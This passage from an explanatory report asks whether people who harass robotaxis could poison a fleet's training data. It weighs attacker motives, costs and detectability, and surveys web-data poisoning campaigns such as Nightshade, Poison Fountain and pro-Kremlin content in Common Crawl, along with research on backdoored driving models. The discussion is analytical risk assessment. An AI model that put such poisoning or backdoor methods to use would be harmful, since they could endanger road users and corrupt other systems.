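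But the experimenters could change what a vehicle did next in the recordings, while a person in traffic controls only their own behaviour. When Messaoud and colleagues used only a car in a certain position as the pattern, the model learned it poorly, most likely because many ordinary cars had been in that position and nothing unusual had followed. A staged scene that looks like normal traffic would probably have the same problem.

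Adding more scenes makes the tampering harder to conceal. In the *Temporal Logic* experiments, a higher share of poisoned data also made the software drive worse in ordinary conditions. Messaoud and colleagues found that grouping similar recordings could greatly reduce how many a person would have to inspect. But their 5 per cent attack had little effect on ordinary performance, so standard accuracy measures would have missed it. How well Waymo's own checks would detect such tampering isn't public.

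The number of people who might poison the training data depends heavily on how many want to change the software and how many could stage the scenes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people interfere, 10 per cent of them want to change the software, 30 per cent of those know about training, 5 per cent of those could stage enough good scenes, and half of those could stay hidden. That leaves 0.75 of a person (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.5). But the steps aren't independent, because anyone who seriously wanted to change the software would find out how it learns. If everyone who wants to change it knows about training, the result rises to 2.5. If nobody who interferes wants to change the software, the result is zero whatever the other numbers are.

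### Who meets which condition

The table checks six kinds of people against the six conditions for poisoning fleet data. Insiders are employees or contractors who can reach the training data. No public case involves an insider at a robotaxi company, so their row is a judgement about what they could do. Waymo's former contract driver in Tempe counts as a repeat offender rather than an insider because he had only driven the vans.

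| | Wants lasting effect | Knows about training | Believable scenes | Repetition | Concealment | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters | Yes, through regulation | Some probably do | No | Yes | Hide faces, publicise acts | With politics |
| Crowds | No sign of it | Unknown | No | No | No | No |
| Lone repeat offenders | Unclear | Unknown | Rarely | Yes | Little | Only with visible results |
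| Testers | Rarely | Some probably do | Yes | Yes | Rarely, most want an audience | Little |
| Fraudsters | No | Don't need to | Yes | Possible with helpers | Hide the intention, but file a claim | Until the money arrives |
| Insiders | Unknown | Yes | Don't need them | Easy | Easier than on the street | Unknown |

None of the groups that interfere with robotaxis on the street meets all six conditions. A team could combine a protester's motive, a tester's skill and a fraudster's discretion, but someone would have to recruit them, and each additional member might reveal the plan.

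Insiders come closest to having the ability to poison training data, and their tampering could be very difficult to detect. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech presented VillainNet, an attack that hides a backdoor in one small part of a driving model. The attack worked 99 per cent of the time when they activated it, and they estimated that checking a model for it would take 66 times as much computing power and time. An insider who could do this would not need to stage anything on a road, so evidence about street interference is of little use for estimating the insider risk.

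### What a cone costs

Someone who wants to hurt a robotaxi company has easier options than poisoning its training data. In July 2023 four members of Safe Street Rebel stopped three cars with traffic cones in about an hour, which is roughly 1.3 person-hours per car. If a poisoning campaign took 500 hours and had a 2 per cent chance of working, both made-up figures, one success would take 25,000 hours on average, enough to stop nearly 19,000 cars with cones. The comparison isn't like-for-like, because one success might affect a whole fleet for weeks. But it would have to do vastly more damage than stopping a car to be worth the time, and the manipulator might never find out that it had worked.

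*Robust Vision Systems* notes that people can fool a car in the moment with physical tricks that need no lasting access to it and can be repeated elsewhere with cheap materials. Poisoning training data generally requires privileged access to the data or a long time near the hardware.

Poisoning training data would become more attractive if the easy methods stopped working, for example if Waymo found a safe way for a car to shake off a cone, or if police started arresting everyone who places one. Even then, most people would probably switch to another visible method, because someone who enjoys watching an egg hit a car is unlikely to be satisfied by a software change that might appear months later. The people with the most reason to switch to poisoning are those who need many cars to fail at once or can't risk being seen interfering.

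Simple methods have kept working so far. Cones were still trapping Waymos in Denver in autumn 2026, more than three years after the Week of Cone. If people switch to poisoning once simpler methods stop working, signs of it should appear mainly after a crackdown or a software fix. Signs of poisoning in a city where coning was still easy would suggest that somebody wanted a result that cones couldn't achieve.

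### The people nobody sees

Most people in the public record wanted an audience or made little effort to avoid attention. A rival company, a hostile state or an organised criminal group would try hard to avoid it, so the record could look much the same whether or not one of them had staged scenes.

If 1,000 people interfered openly, each with a 50 per cent chance of becoming known, about 500 of them would come to light. If another ten worked in secret, each with a 1 per cent chance of becoming known, there would be about a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of them did. Someone who initially thought ten secret manipulators and none equally likely should therefore, after seeing no case of secret manipulation, still give the ten a probability of about 47 per cent.

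The lack of known cases is therefore very weak evidence against hidden manipulators, and no evidence for them. Their motives and alternatives are a better guide, and these mostly suggest that they would not stage scenes. A rival company would understand fleet learning and could pay helpers, but a Waymo that hurt someone could damage public trust in the rival's cars too, and exposure might put the rival out of business. Organised criminals would need a way to make money from changing the cars' behaviour, and those who stage collisions would prefer the cars to stay predictable.

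A state can be more patient and doesn't need a profit. There is already good evidence that people close to a state have targeted online training data. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use for training. Its report, *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), says the archive contained material from the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab considers the network "almost certainly intended" to shape some chatbots' answers.

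DFRLab could check because Common Crawl is public. Outsiders can't audit Waymo's recordings the same way, so if a state had tried something similar with traffic, Waymo would have to find it itself.

### Contamination without a plot

Interference can distort what a fleet's software learns even when nobody intends it to. The cars record it when someone puts a traffic cone on a hood, a crowd surrounds a car, or a driver squeezes in front of a Waymo, and the programs that pick training examples can't detect people's motives.

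Selection may even increase the share of these scenes. Waymo's Critic looks for moments when something went wrong, and a car that somebody has trapped or forced to react suddenly will often seem to have driven badly. If one recording in 100,000 contained interference, and the Critic selected half of those but only one in 1,000 of the rest, interference would make up about one in 200 of the selected recordings, a 500-fold increase. These rates are hypothetical, as the true ones aren't public.

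Mild exploitation probably matters more than vandalism because it is much more common. Recordings of close cut-ins show how people treat a Waymo, but engineers would make wrong predictions if they used them to predict how people treat each other. The recordings could also become outdated if the cars became more assertive and drivers stopped cutting in. Engineers call this kind of change in the data concept drift, and *Robust Vision Systems* notes that its effects can resemble those of deliberate tampering.

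Interference can leave gaps too, as the PT Cruiser driver's harassment did when Waymo's backup drivers took over from the software.

Accidental distortions in the training data probably don't cancel out, even though nobody intends them, because people who exploit the cars' caution all skew the data in the same direction. Depending on how Waymo corrects for this, the result might be a pushier car, or one that treats people as dangerous, as the former federal adviser Selika Josiah Talbott feared. There is no public evidence that interference has caused either. Discarding every recording of interference wouldn't be a good solution, because the cars have to learn to cope with hostile people.

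Accidental contamination is very likely more common than deliberate poisoning, since close cut-ins certainly appear in Waymo's recordings and no poisoning plot is publicly known. Waymo can sometimes deal with the problem without knowing the motive. Checking whether a few places, vehicles or weeks supply too many of the training examples would help against a person who repeatedly throws eggs at the cars, and also against a group that stages scenes without spreading them out.

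### People who do target training data

On the internet, unlike in the robotaxi record, people who set out to corrupt training data are easy to find.

Some artists try to poison training data. Nightshade, a program from researchers at the University of Chicago, changes an image in ways that people barely notice but that mislead an AI model trained on it. Artists who use it mostly object to companies training on their work without permission. It is unclear how many altered images have reached training sets, or whether they have made any commercial model worse. People still recommend the program. *AI NEEDS OUR DATA TO SURVIVE*, a social media post by SugarRhi~ (2026), listed it among six tools for protecting work and spoiling data, and got 207 likes.

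Website owners have set traps for crawlers, the programs that copy web pages for AI companies. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* (2025) describes traps for those that ignore a site's request to stay away. One source of anger was the amount of copying, since critics had accused Anthropic's crawler of hitting websites a million or more times a day. A trap may also reward its owner quickly, because the owner can presumably see in the site's logs that a crawler is stuck.

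Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, is more openly hostile. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the group gives website owners links to faulty code for crawlers to collect. The group declares on its website, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and a source told The Register, a technology news site, that the group's members work for major US AI companies. At the launch, it was unclear how many website owners would take part or whether AI companies could easily filter out the code.

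The Reddit group r/poison also started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Following a group takes one click, so most of these followers have probably never poisoned anything. The article reports that misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to claim falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

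Such successes are weaker evidence of poisoned *training* than they look. *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page of lies about tech reporters' skill at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating them. Companies don't normally retrain a large model that quickly, so the chatbots had probably found the page by searching the web. The rabies story may have spread the same way. Wilkowski's Polish overview, *AI poisoning* (2026), accepts that people can often manipulate AI systems but doubts that this amounts to resistance against the exploitation of creative work.

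Still, these campaigns show that some people will try to damage AI models without any clear sign that it is working. That answers part of the case against motivated manipulators on the street. The other part is cost, and the internet is much cheaper:

- The crawler comes to the website, so the owner never has to stand in a road or face a camera.
- Software can produce another thousand bad pages for almost nothing, while the Denver man's thirtieth egging presumably took him about as long as his first.
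- A web page can become a training example more or less as it stands, but Waymo corrects bad driving before training on it.
- Artists alter their own pictures, which feels like self-defence. Staging traffic involves strangers who have done nothing to the person staging it.

The possible harm is different too. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of collateral damage from poisoning chatbots, but a badly trained car could kill someone. That risk would deter many people who are happy to feed nonsense to a web crawler.

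Poison Fountain publicises its campaign while its bad data sits out of sight on ordinary websites. This weakens one reason for doubting that protesters would turn to poisoning, which is that protest needs publicity but poisoning needs secrecy. A street group could likewise announce that it was staging scenes without saying which ones, and not knowing which scenes were staged might trouble Waymo more than the scenes themselves. But Waymo knows when and where its cars made each recording, so it could examine the recordings from that city much more closely. A company that copies billions of strangers' web pages would find it harder to narrow its search in this way.

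### What security researchers think

Researchers broadly agree that poisoned training data could make a self-driving car behave dangerously, but they disagree about how easily anyone could insert it, mostly because they assume different kinds of attackers.

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) classifies 21 studies of attacks that made a whole vehicle or drone fail. Only three involved attacks during training, and the paper treats all three as inside jobs, which would need a break-in or an accomplice at the company. It describes the access needed for poisoning as hard to get in the real world, and attacks on a car already in use as more realistic. But most of those attacks assumed detailed knowledge of the car's AI model, so they aren't easy either. The number of studies reflects what academics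 chose to investigate, which may differ from what attackers would choose.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, reach almost the opposite ranking. They rate poisoning as highly feasible because bad data is easy to inject, and placing a misleading object in front of a car as only moderately feasible because the attacker has to be there. But the poisoning they rate involves uploading doctored images to a training set, which may be easy with a public collection and is presumably much harder with Waymo's. Someone who stages scenes has to be there in person and can't upload anything, so the high rating doesn't apply to staged scenes.

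A high risk score can also have little to do with how likely an attack is. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) gives a score of 3.8 to poisoning a car's decision-making model and 3 to faking a sensor's identity. Each score is the average of five ratings, none of which measures whether anyone wants to carry out the attack. The two threats are rated equally easy to exploit, and poisoning scores higher mainly because it would affect more people.

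Laboratory studies often assume that the attacker can already alter the training data, which would be the hardest step for someone on the street. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), the attacker has complete access to the training data. For *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (2026), researchers deleted half the points from selected 3D scans and then retrained a classifier. These are sensible ways to measure damage, but a person at the kerb has no such access. Grosse and Alahi concluded from their review that the field badly needs more realistic security evaluations.

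*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) offers a four-level scale for research on such threats, from general theory to a weakness that someone has exploited in practice. Poisoning through staged street scenes has not reached the top level in any publicly known case.

European governments seem to worry more about suppliers than about people on the street. *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (NIS Cooperation Group, 2026), a joint assessment by EU member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, identified 107 risks. One of the 14 most serious is that a hostile country could change a driving system during training so that it misbehaves in particular situations abroad. The group's main concern is that a government could coerce a supplier into helping.

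The assessment found no recorded attacks aimed directly at a car's onboard AI. Contributing experts considered such attacks plausible, and the group warned that one would be hard to prove or to trace to those responsible. But a government that could tamper with the AI's training through a supplier would have little reason to send people to stage traffic scenes.
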